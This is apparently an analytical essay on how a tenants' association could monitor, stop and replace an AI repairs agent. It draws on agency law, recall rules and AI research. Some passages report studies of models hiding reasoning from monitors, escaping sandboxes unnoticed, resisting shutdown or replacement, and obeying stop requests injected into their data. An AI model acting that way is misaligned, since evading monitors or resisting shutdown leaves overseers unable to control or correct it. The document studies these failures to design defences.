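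This works less well if the agent can hide what it is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

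One such property is that models write down their reasoning when a task is hard. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning cannot check reasoning that the agent never wrote down. Newer models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still have trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words.

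The researchers also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can do. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 of every 100 runs. Its usual safeguards were off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. Because the researchers told the models to escape, the test doesn't show how often an ordinary agent would try. 凤凰网 adds that monitoring remains useful but that the institute sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

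Human judges face a related difficulty. If a task takes a skilled person 30 hours, an expert who repeats it to check an agent's answer needs most of a working week. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's data but still found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A monitor from the agent's developer is a poor choice for the tenants, since the two may share errors. The agent's supplier should not choose the monitor either. If the board uses one AI system to dismiss another automatically, somebody must also be able to judge the system that does the dismissing.

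### Who judges the judge

Tenants who cannot assess boilers may be unable to assess surveyors. If they need an expert to choose the surveyor, they also need someone to choose that expert, and so on. British MPs faced this problem when they tried to examine METR's work. The chair of the Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026 about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted version. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

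The regress is less serious than it seems, because the tenants don't need to be sure of choosing a good surveyor. Suppose a good surveyor judges agents fairly well, which is worth 0.128 to an association in the dismissal formula. A bad one is as misled as the worst tenants and leaves the association 0.016 worse off. If the tenants follow whichever surveyor they get, they gain on average as long as their chance of choosing a good one is above one in nine. If changing agents costs 0.1, they need a chance of about three in ten. These figures leave out the surveyor's fee, and they compare following a surveyor with never dismissing an agent.

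A judge can also be easier to test than the agent. The plumber could hide 20 known faults among the jobs the surveyor reviews, and the tenants would only have to count how many the surveyor finds. A surveyor who detects 90 per cent of faults would find about 18, and one who detects 20 per cent would find about four. People could test an AI monitor the same way, but they can plant only the kinds of fault they already know about, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

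Two surveyors who work separately provide another check. If one passes the boilers and the other condemns them, the tenants know that at least one is wrong and can ask each to explain. Agreement is weaker evidence because both could make the same mistake, particularly if they trained at the same firm or rely on the same software.

Drawing judges by lottery removes the need to choose them well, which is part of its appeal in Athens and in Vandamme's proposal. It also stops the people being judged from picking a friendly judge. But it works only if the pool contains enough competent people. Fifteen tenants drawn at random could decide whether the board broke a promise, but they would probably need a surveyor to tell them whether a pipe will last ten years.

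The association could combine these methods. A tenants' federation would list qualified surveyors with no ties to the supplier, and a lottery would pick one to serve for three years. The supplier would pay a fixed levy towards her fee but could not withhold it. She would see all the agent's records and publish everything except tenants' private details. Only the general meeting could dismiss her. If she found nothing wrong in her first year, the tenants could use the planted faults to tell whether the agent had done well or she had not looked.

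## Whether an order to stop actually stops an AI agent

When Californians recalled Governor Gray Davis in 2003, he kept his powers until his successor took the oath on 17 November. After that, state employees would have ignored any order he signed. The tenants can also set a date for dismissing their repairs agent, but computers will keep carrying out its instructions until somebody changes their settings. The agent may already have told the bank to pay a roofer on Friday, or asked another agent to find a plasterer. The payment and the search can still go ahead after the board has switched the repairs agent off.

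Part of an AI agent's authority exists outside the agent. A credential, such as a password or an access token (a code that a service accepts as proof of permission), works until the service stops accepting it. A queue stores messages that another program will act on later, and a scheduled task starts by itself at a set time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent can also hand work to other agents, which may continue after the first agent has changed its plans. A program that gets no reply may even repeat an action that already succeeded.

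### A cancelled job that still goes ahead

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example with a shared worker, a program that does jobs for two principals. To apply it to the tenants, suppose the repairs agent books contractors through a booking agent that also works for a second housing association. On Tuesday the repairs agent reserves a roofer and leaves a message in the booking agent's queue to confirm on Thursday and pay a deposit of £1,800. On Wednesday the board dismisses the repairs agent. The software acknowledges the cancellation, the board revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process (the running program) ends. On Thursday the booking agent still reads the message, confirms the roofer and pays the deposit.

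All three of Wednesday's reports were true, but each was about something narrower than the board wanted to know.

| What the board sees | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The software acknowledges the cancellation | It has received the request and may have tried to comply | Work already under way, or passed to other agents, can finish |
| The service no longer accepts the token | Nobody can use that token again | Other credentials created with it may still work, and so may jobs the service has already accepted |
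| The process has ended | One program is no longer running | Queued messages, scheduled tasks and other agents can carry on without it |

Zhu and Wang's remedy has two main steps. The principal first retires the old authority in a central record, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service that can carry out actions, such as the bank, then adds a fence, a rule to refuse anything that relies on the retired authority. In a small test, a late action took effect in both runs that used cancellation alone, and in the one run that only retired the authority centrally. When the service also had a fence, it refused the late action in both runs. It also refused after a restart, and when a program with outdated information tried again.

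The actions in this test were harmless records on a test system, and no outside company took part, so the test shows only that the fence works in principle. The tenants would still have to find a bank and a booking company that offer one.

Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts after a stop order: the old authority can no longer cause anything, it still can, or nobody can tell. The third applies to services that do not reveal what they still have in progress. Two such services can look identical from outside when only one has a payment pending, so waiting longer cannot show whether a payment is still to come. Even under the first verdict, completed acts stand. If the bank paid the deposit before it blocked the old authority, the association has to ask the roofer for the money back.

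### Stopping agents that someone else still needs

The board could try to prevent Thursday's payment by having the booking agent shut down as well, but the second association would then lose its bookings too. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a rule to avoid this. It represents each delegation as an arrow from the giver of authority to the receiver. An agent may keep working as long as at least one path of valid arrows leads to it from a principal. When somebody withdraws a delegation, the rule stops only the agents that have no such path left.

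The set reach(*G*) contains every agent that some path reaches in the whole network *G*. If a principal withdraws delegation *e*, the agents to stop are those in reach(*G*) but not in reach(*G* without *e*). A computer can find them by tracing the paths twice, once with *e* and once without it.

Suppose the booking agent and the repairs agent belong to the same supplier, and the booking agent has another company's payment agent pay the deposits. The table compares the rule with simpler ones.

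| What happens | Agents the rule stops | What a simpler rule does |
|---|---|---|
| The tenants withdraw, and the second association still uses the booking agent | Neither | Stopping everything further down the chain shuts off both the booking and the payment agent |
| The tenants withdraw, and nobody else uses the booking agent | Both | Looking only at the supplier's own agents misses the payment agent |
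| Both associations withdraw at the same moment | Both | Checking each withdrawal separately stops neither, because each time the other path still seems valid |

Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of software built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit for AI agents. In 320 cases, the rule kept a shared agent working when shutting down the whole branch would have stopped it. The runs cover only 25 situations, each repeated 20 times, so they are better evidence that the rule works as intended than that shared agents are common.

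The rule assumes that one source of authority is enough. If the association required both the board and its treasurer to authorise payments, an agent would have to stop when either withdrew. The rule also determines only which agents may continue, not what happens to the jobs they already have. The booking agent may keep working for the second association while the tenants' roofer booking is still in its queue. Under Zhu and Wang's remedy, that job has to end unless the second association has its own authority for exactly the same job and takes it over.

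### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a toolkit that supplies common parts such as a pause for human approval, a cancel command and a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these controls do what their names suggest. He ran small programs on six frameworks to check four guarantees that users would take for granted. The programs involved no AI model, so any failure came from the framework.

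| What a user would expect | What went wrong | How many frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| While the agent waits for approval, nothing that needs approval goes ahead | Another action in the same step took effect during the pause | All five that can pause for approval beforehand |
| A rejected action never happens | It had already happened when the person rejected it | The same five |
| When work resumes, each action happens only once | An action finished before the pause happened again | Two of the five tested |
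| After a cancellation or time limit, nothing more happens | An action in progress took effect afterwards | All six after cancellation in at least one set-up, three after a time limit |

None of the six frameworks kept all four promises. CrewAI, the sixth, lets people review an action only after the agent has taken it, so it could not break the first two promises. Khan does not call every failure a bug, because some frameworks work this way by design and one documents that it repeats actions, though a board member who clicks "reject" is unlikely to have read the documentation.

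The most serious failure happens during the approval pause. Suppose the agent tries to order a boiler and pay the deposit in the same step, and both need the board's approval. The framework stops the order and asks the board, but the deposit goes out before anyone can answer, so replying faster would not help.

Khan then tested real models on three tasks chosen because they were likely to cause this problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the agent was supposed to be waiting. This happened in 133 of the 300 runs with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and in none of the runs with a DeepSeek model. Whenever a model requested the actions together, the framework let one through.

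Ordinary tasks carried a lower risk. On a standard set of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, two models mostly looked things up in parallel but made changes one at a time. Khan also collected 13 public reports of similar failures, mainly involving repeated actions and approval requests that the software mixed up, but none described an action that took effect while someone was deciding whether to allow it. The 215 leaks therefore don't show how often this happens in everyday use. Still, the low rate depends on models making changes one at a time. Many repairs need two consequential actions, such as deleting something and then deploying new software. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs of this kind, it requested both actions at once in all 500 runs.

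Khan's fix is a gate, a separate program outside the framework that every action affecting the outside world has to pass through. The gate holds each action until someone approves or rejects it, and blocks rejected actions, repeats, and everything from a cancelled run. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked, and each action took only about a thousandth of a second longer. Like the payment limit at the bank, the gate works whatever the agent does. But it controls only the actions that pass through it, so if the agent can also order parts by email and nobody has connected the email account to the gate, those orders will still go out. It also can't recall a payment it has already released.

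### Whether the agent obeys, and whose orders

In recent tests, AI models obeyed most orders to stop, but not all. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models and found none that always complied. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which some models tried to prevent their own shutdown or replacement. A gate or a fence limits the damage from such resistance because it works whether or not the agent has any reason to defer to its principal.

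An agent that obeys orders to stop may also obey people who have no authority to give them. Biyani and colleagues placed unauthorised stop requests in the data that agents read during their work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with published weights, obeyed none, but it also ignored 47.5 per cent of genuine requests on one set of tasks when it could not check who sent them. When it could verify a digital signature, that share fell to 11.7 per cent.

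The tenants should therefore give the board a signing key and have the agent check that any stop order is signed with it. Otherwise a contractor who had lost the association's business could halt everyone's repairs by writing a stop request into an invoice.

### OpenAI's 35-second limit

In November 2026 OpenAI described a system that can stop any of the models at work in its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that an earlier alert at the company should have led to a stop but did not.

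凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains why a stop can be delayed. A model has to request computing for each new piece of output, and the system checks each request to see whether the job still has permission. After someone orders a stop, the next request should fail, but the computers keep a temporary copy of recent permissions to save time, and an old copy can remain valid for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. If the control system breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests until it works again, so a fault cannot leave models running unchecked.

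The figure is a maximum that OpenAI states for its own research jobs. OpenAI handles the models it supplies to customers separately, so the limit does not apply to a housing association. The limit also covers only the model's output, and a command the model sent a minute earlier may still be running elsewhere. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI reduces that danger by keeping models in sandboxes during research. The repairs agent cannot work in a sandbox, because its job is to pay real contractors.

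A faulty agent that made a £2,000 payment every five seconds could make seven payments, totalling £14,000, in the 35 seconds before it stopped. In normal use the agent handles about six requests a day and would probably pay nobody in that time. The tenants' recall procedure takes up to 51 days after a fault appears, so a faster technical stop would barely shorten it. A faster stop would matter a great deal, however, if 50 tenants used their emergency power to suspend payments.

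### Contractors who have not heard

Stopping the software does not always end the association's obligations. Suppose the dismissed booking agent confirms the roofer on Thursday, and the bank refuses the deposit because it has blocked the agent's payments. The roofer doesn't know about the dismissal, so he buys the slates and starts work. The association may well have to pay him, even though the agent no longer had any authority.

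Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal who has led an outsider to believe that an agent may act can remain bound until the outsider has notice, or should have realised, that this has changed. In *Summers v Solomon* (1857), the owner of a jeweller's shop had regularly paid for goods that his manager ordered from a supplier. The manager left the job, ordered more jewellery in the owner's name and disappeared with it. The owner had to pay because he had never told the supplier that the manager had left.

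The rule places the loss on the person who could most easily have prevented it. The owner could have warned the supplier by letter, and the supplier could not see what had happened inside the owner's business. Without the rule, a careful roofer would have to ring the association before every job to ask whether its agent still acted for it, and much of the benefit of having an agent would disappear.

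The notice a principal must give depends on who receives it. Under Britain's Partnership Act 1890, for example, announcing in the official *Gazette* that a partner has left a firm is enough notice for people who have never dealt with the firm, but not for those who have. By analogy, the association should write to every contractor the agent has used and put a notice on its website for everyone else.

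Courts have yet to settle how these rules apply to AI agents, which may not be agents in the legal sense. But the roofer's claim would rest on the association's own conduct, since it had let software place orders in its name and had paid the bills. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, stress that permission in a computer system is different from legal authority. A token may keep working after the agent has lost all right to use it, and the roofer may have a valid claim even after the token has stopped working. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties each AI agent to a legally responsible person. Contractors could check it before starting work, and their software could do so automatically, so that notice would take seconds.

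### How the association could test its stop order

The tenants should test the stop order before they need it, and again whenever the supplier changes the model or connects the agent to a new service. Their independent surveyor could supervise the tests, which need only small sums and made-up jobs.

| What the association does | The stop order passes if |
|---|---|
| Asks the bank, the booking company and the firm that runs the door locks what they hold under the agent's authority | Their lists match the board's own list of credentials, queued jobs, scheduled payments and other agents |
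| Has the agent schedule a £1 payment to another of the association's accounts, then stops the agent | The £1 never arrives |
| Tries the agent's old token and door codes | The bank and the doors refuse them |
| Rejects an invented order while the agent is busy with other jobs | The contractor never receives the order |
| Restarts the software after the stop | No old job resumes |
| Sends a stop order without the board's signature | The agent keeps working |
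| Disconnects the gate | The agent cannot pay or order anything |
| Asks the second association to book a plumber | The booking goes through |
| Rings five contractors the next day | All five know about the dismissal |

The board should also record the time between the order and the last event the agent caused. A test that lasts one afternoon will miss boiler maintenance that the agent has scheduled for October, so the services' own lists are better evidence that the agent has stopped than a few hours without activity.

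Some company probably won't know whether it still has a job waiting. The board should treat that answer as a failure and cut off whatever the job would need, usually money. If the agent pays from the association's main account, closing that account would also stop the plumber's wages. The association would do better to give the agent its own account from the start, with no overdraft and only enough money for a month's repairs. The board could then empty that account on the day of the dismissal, and any forgotten payment would fail.

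## Whether a replacement exists and what changing costs

The board can cut off the repairs agent's money in an afternoon, but the tenants will send in about 40 new requests the following week, and somebody has to deal with them. An agent that handles many of them badly may still be better than no agent. The value of a right to dismiss therefore depends on who takes over and how much goes wrong during the change.

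### Three rules for choosing a successor

Under California's old rules, people voting on the recall of a state official decided on one ballot whether to remove the official and who should take over if the recall succeeded. There were 135 candidates for successor in 2003 and 46 in 2021, according to the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Changes Recall Election Process for Statewide Officers*. Removal needed a majority, but the successor needed only more votes than any other candidate, and the official facing recall could not be a candidate. An official with 49 per cent support could therefore lose the post to someone with much less.

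In 2003, Schwarzenegger won about 4.2 million votes, more than the roughly 4 million cast to keep Davis. But when voters recalled a state senator, Josh Newman, in 2018, about 42 per cent voted to keep him, and his successor won with only about a third of the vote. Newman regained a seat in 2020 and wrote the proposal that became Proposition 5.

Voters approved Proposition 5 in November 2026, by about 52 per cent to 48 with most of the votes counted. It drops the second question, so voters decide only whether to remove the official. The voter guide shows that the way a successor is chosen depends on the office, although the news site CalMatters describes only a follow-up election. A special election usually fills a legislator's seat, and the removed legislator may stand in it. If voters remove the governor, the lieutenant governor takes over until the next statewide election or, if the recall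 comes later in the term, for the rest of it. The governor appoints successors to other executive offices.

Opponents compared this to trading in a car without knowing which one you'll get in return. The complaint is fair for an attorney general, whose successor the governor would pick, but weaker for a governor, because voters know the lieutenant governor would take over. GrowSF's *Proposition 5*, a campaign group's case for the change, points out that San Francisco already works this way. In 2022 its voters removed three school board members and the district attorney, and the mayor appointed their successors. One of the removed board members ran again that November and lost.

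Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, cannot vote a chancellor out without choosing a successor. In this procedure, called a constructive vote of no confidence, a majority of all members must elect the new chancellor at least 48 hours after the motion is introduced. West Germany put the rule in its 1949 constitution because Communists and Nazis in the Weimar Republic could vote together against a government although they would never have agreed on another. The Bundestag has held two such votes. Rainer Barzel fell two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt in 1972, and Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt in 1982.

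Suppose 600 of the 1,000 tenants want to remove their agent. Of these, 350 prefer an agent from a rival supplier and 250 want the association to employ people again. The other 400 want to keep the agent, and they leave any question about its successor blank unless they can vote for the agent itself.

| Rule | What tenants need to know | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one ballot | Whether the agent is worse than whichever successor is likely to win | The agent goes, and the rival takes over with 350 votes |
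| Removal first, successor later | Whether the agent is worse than a successor they may not be able to name yet | The agent goes, but if it can compete in the second vote and the most votes win, it returns with 400 |
| Removal only by naming a successor | Whether one particular successor would be better | The agent stays, because neither alternative has 501 votes |

Removal first seems easier for voters only because it lets them ignore the successor they will have to live with. The German rule makes them compare the current agent with its proposed successor, which is the comparison that matters. This suits tenants who could compare two agents on the same jobs but could not say whether either was good. However, a dangerous agent stays in place while its critics argue about what should replace it. The tenants can deal with that danger separately by suspending the agent's payments, which requires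 no successor.

### How a costly change demands better judgement

In the dismissal formula, *c* is the switching cost relative to the difference between a good agent and a bad one. It includes fees, staff time and the mistakes a new agent makes while learning about the building. So far the tenants have mostly changed agents for free.

Now let them judge good and bad agents equally well, so that they dismiss a share *a* of the bad ones and 1 − *a* of the good ones. Dismissal then pays on average only if

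*a*/(1 − *a*) > *p*(1 − *p* + *c*) / [(1 − *p*)(*p* − *c*)].

With 80 per cent of agents good, the formula gives these results:

| Switching cost | Accuracy needed to break even | Gain for tenants who are right 70% of the time | Gain for tenants who are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.064 | 0.128 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 0.026 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 73% | −0.012 | 0.076 |
| 0.3 | 80% | −0.050 | 0.050 |
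| 0.5 | 90% | −0.126 | −0.002 |

A higher replacement cost makes a correct dismissal worth less and a mistaken one more harmful. At a cost of 0.8, no level of accuracy makes dismissal worthwhile, because even tenants who are certain their agent is bad would spend as much on the change as they could expect to gain.

Dependence on an agent can therefore weaken the right to dismiss it even if nobody's judgement gets worse. Tenants who are right 70 per cent of the time do well to act on their opinion in the first year, when changing costs 0.1. Five years later, the agent holds all the records, contractors have built their schedules around its booking system, and changing costs 0.3. The tenants' judgement is as good as before, but they now do better not to act on it. A supplier who realises this can raise its fee or let the service slip, as long as staying remains slightly better for the tenants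 than leaving.

The value of *c* also depends on the period over which tenants count the benefit. If changing agents costs £20,000 once, and a good agent is worth £40,000 a year more than a bad one, *c* is 0.5 over one year but only 0.1 over five. Tenants who expect to keep the next agent for five years can therefore act on much weaker evidence. But they have less reason to expect this of an AI agent, because its supplier may change the model within months.

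### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT and was surprised by how difficult the change was for users. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, so many customers protested that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that only paying subscribers got the model back.

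OpenAI (2026) later explained that subscribers gave two reasons. They needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas to a new model, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The time needed to move is an ordinary switching cost. The preference for warmth is harder to interpret, because people often like a flattering system better than a more accurate one. In either case, the new model did not immediately suit everyone who had organised their work or free time around the old one, even though it was more capable on most tasks.

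OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. By then it had made its newer models warmer, and it reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure probably understates demand, since people without a subscription could not choose the model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to make their own substitute.

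Business customers got more time. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reports that developers got about three months' notice that OpenAI would end API access to one version they had built into their products, while other versions stayed available. Organisations can also switch some older models back on for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

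GPT-4o's users never had a right to keep or dismiss it. They got it back because they complained loudly and OpenAI could still run it. But the six months when both generations were available seem to have helped, because most people had switched to the newer models by the end. The tenants could copy this by running the old and new agents side by side for a few weeks and letting only one make payments.

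### Seven months to replace Claude at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense knew why it wanted to dismiss its AI supplier, Anthropic, so its experience shows how hard a change is for a principal that has already made up its mind. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

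On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and allowed six months to hand its work to another provider, as Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports. A week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which set a deadline of 2 September.

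Another supplier was available almost at once. NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the ban. Replacing Claude took far longer. The United States had gone to war with Iran the day after Trump's order, and Claude was part of Maven, a Palantir system the military uses to analyse intelligence. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

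The department missed its deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. On 5 October, 220 days after the original order, an official said that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Genbeta, 2026) notes that nobody has explained the delay.

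Accounts conflict over how long the military kept using Claude. Michael said that all Maven work had moved "months ago". But former officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, told the BBC that the military used Claude until late September, including for operations against Iran. Genbeta reports that it was still in Maven after the deadline. An outsider cannot tell which account is right, but the official statement of 5 October shows that the department regards the change as complete.

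It is also unclear what the Pentagon lost by switching. In *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), Palantir's chief technology officer says that the change had no effect on operations, and that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as some with published weights. Michael said that many users liked the new models better. Neither is neutral, since Palantir sells the ability to switch models and Michael was defending his own department's decision. Michael's admission that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model is more persuasive, because it doesn't make him look good.

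Courts have disagreed about whether the government can punish an AI supplier, but not about whether it can change suppliers. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government could stop using Claude and switch providers, but could not blacklist Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law, and Anthropic said it was considering further review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). As in agency law, the principal could end the relationship, and the dispute was over what else it owed the other party.

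A housing association could replace its AI agents much faster, because it has no classified networks and is not at war. But it has far less money and nobody whose job is to manage such a change.

### Skills that fade while the agent does the work

If no other agent is ready, people have to do the work themselves, and they may have forgotten how. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this loss of skill among doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per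 cent) after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

The study cannot prove that the AI system caused the drop, because the researchers did not assign patients at random to the two periods, and the clinics were much busier in the second. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in about 25 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period. This suggests that the patients or the workload had changed too. The result is a good reason to test for lost skills, but it does not reliably show how quickly people lose them.

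*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) describes an experiment that helps show which skills are at risk. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation turned off. Most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. By analogy, the association's plumber will probably remember how to repair a boiler, but may get worse at deciding which of 40 repairs should come first.

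New staff may never learn to do the work themselves. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which almost 1,000 Turkish school students received different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam where AI was not allowed. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. An association that hires someone to supervise its agent should therefore have them rank some requests before they see the agent's list.

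In the dismissal formula, loss of skill raises the switching cost, because the staff cannot cover the work between one agent and the next. It also makes the tenants' judgement less accurate just when they need it to be more accurate.

### When a few companies supply everyone

The formula assumes that each replacement is a fresh draw from a pool in which 80 per cent of agents are good. A market with ten repairs agents might offer much less choice. Say eight of the ten run on the same model, and the association dismisses one of the eight for a fault in that model. Seven of the nine remaining agents have the same fault, so a replacement picked at random has at most a 22 per cent chance of being good. A switching cost above 0.22 would then make dismissal a mistake even for tenants who are certain that their agent is bad. The easiest remedy is to make suppliers disclose which model they use.

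Few companies make the most capable models. Menlo Ventures estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models. The estimate is a year old and Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but even a much lower share would mean that most agents depend on a handful of developers.

Concentration also limits a principal who objects to a supplier's terms. NPR reports that OpenAI said it had sought limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to those for which the Pentagon had just dismissed Anthropic, though it later had to amend its agreement. The Pentagon is a large enough customer to negotiate, but if every supplier of repairs agents demanded a three-year contract, 1,000 tenants could dismiss one supplier after another and still have to sign for three years.

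When a developer retires a popular model, many landlords need a new agent at once, so a replacement may have a long waiting list. Using a model with published weights avoids the rush, but somebody has to fix security problems and pay for the computers that run it.

### Keeping the old model

A dismissal is less risky if the principal can undo it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It said this was partly because some users value a particular model and some researchers want to study old ones.

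Under the formula, the option to return to a dismissed agent could be valuable. With a switching cost of 0.1, tenants who dismiss a good agent lose 0.3 on average, because the replacement may be bad. Suppose that tenants who have tried both agents can tell at once which is better, and can return to the first for another 0.1. They then lose 0.1 for the first change, plus a one-in-five chance of losing 0.1 for the second, or 0.12 on average. The accuracy they need falls from 63 per cent to 41, so even a coin toss would be accurate enough to start a change, because they would learn more by trying the second agent. This works only for faults that show up quickly, and not for one like neglecting the pipes, which a month with each agent would not reveal.

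Anthropic promised to store its models, but not to keep them all available to customers. The company says the cost of keeping models in service grows roughly in proportion to their number. This promise would not give a tenant the right to get an old model back, just as users had no right to get GPT-4o back. To make a replacement reversible, the association would need a contract that keeps the old agent available for, say, three months after a change, along with the settings and connections it needs. The old agent's permission to make payments should stay off unless the tenants vote to bring it back.

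### What the housing association would keep in reserve

The association's first backup is people who can do the agent's work. For one week every three months, the plumber and a member of the office staff could run repairs without the agent, handling about 150 requests a year. Casner's study of pilots suggests that they should practise ranking requests, choosing contractors and spotting false information, as well as doing repairs. The surveyor could compare their decisions with those from earlier years. If they can no longer get through a week's requests, the association has come to depend on the agent more than it thought.

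The second is a set of records that another agent or person can use. These should include open requests, past repairs, quotes, prices, warranties, service dates and the reasons for important decisions. The board should receive a copy every week in a common format, because a supplier that has just lost the contract has little incentive to prepare one carefully. The board can test the copy by asking somebody who has never used the agent to find out from it when a particular boiler was last serviced. The European Union's Data Act gives customers of most cloud services a right to leave with at most two months' notice and take their data, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. A British association would have to write similar terms into its contract.

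The third is a standby agent from a different supplier, running on a different model. Every few months it could rank a hundred old requests, without access to the bank account or the door codes. The surveyor would compare its choices with the current agent's and with what happened afterwards. Once a year it should run one of the eight blocks for two weeks, since an agent that does well on old records may still fail at live tasks such as getting a plumber on the phone.

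With this reserve, the tenants could combine the best parts of the three succession rules. The general meeting would name the second agent as successor in advance, so tenants would know the replacement before a recall, just as Californians know who their lieutenant governor is. A recall vote would then be a choice between two agents whose records tenants can compare. If the second agent also performed badly, the staff could run repairs until the tenants chose a third.

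The reserve costs money, and the dismissal formula gives a rough idea of how much it is worth. Suppose tenants review their agent once a year and judge correctly nine times out of ten, and a good agent is worth £40,000 a year more than a bad one. Without the reserve, switching costs £20,000 and the tenants' right of dismissal is worth nothing. If the reserve reduces that cost to £4,000, the right is worth about £4,080 a year. That might pay for the second agent and the exported records, but it would not pay for another member of staff. Keeping people who know the work is easier to justify as insurance, because the association would also need them if the developer withdrew a model that the tenants were happy with.
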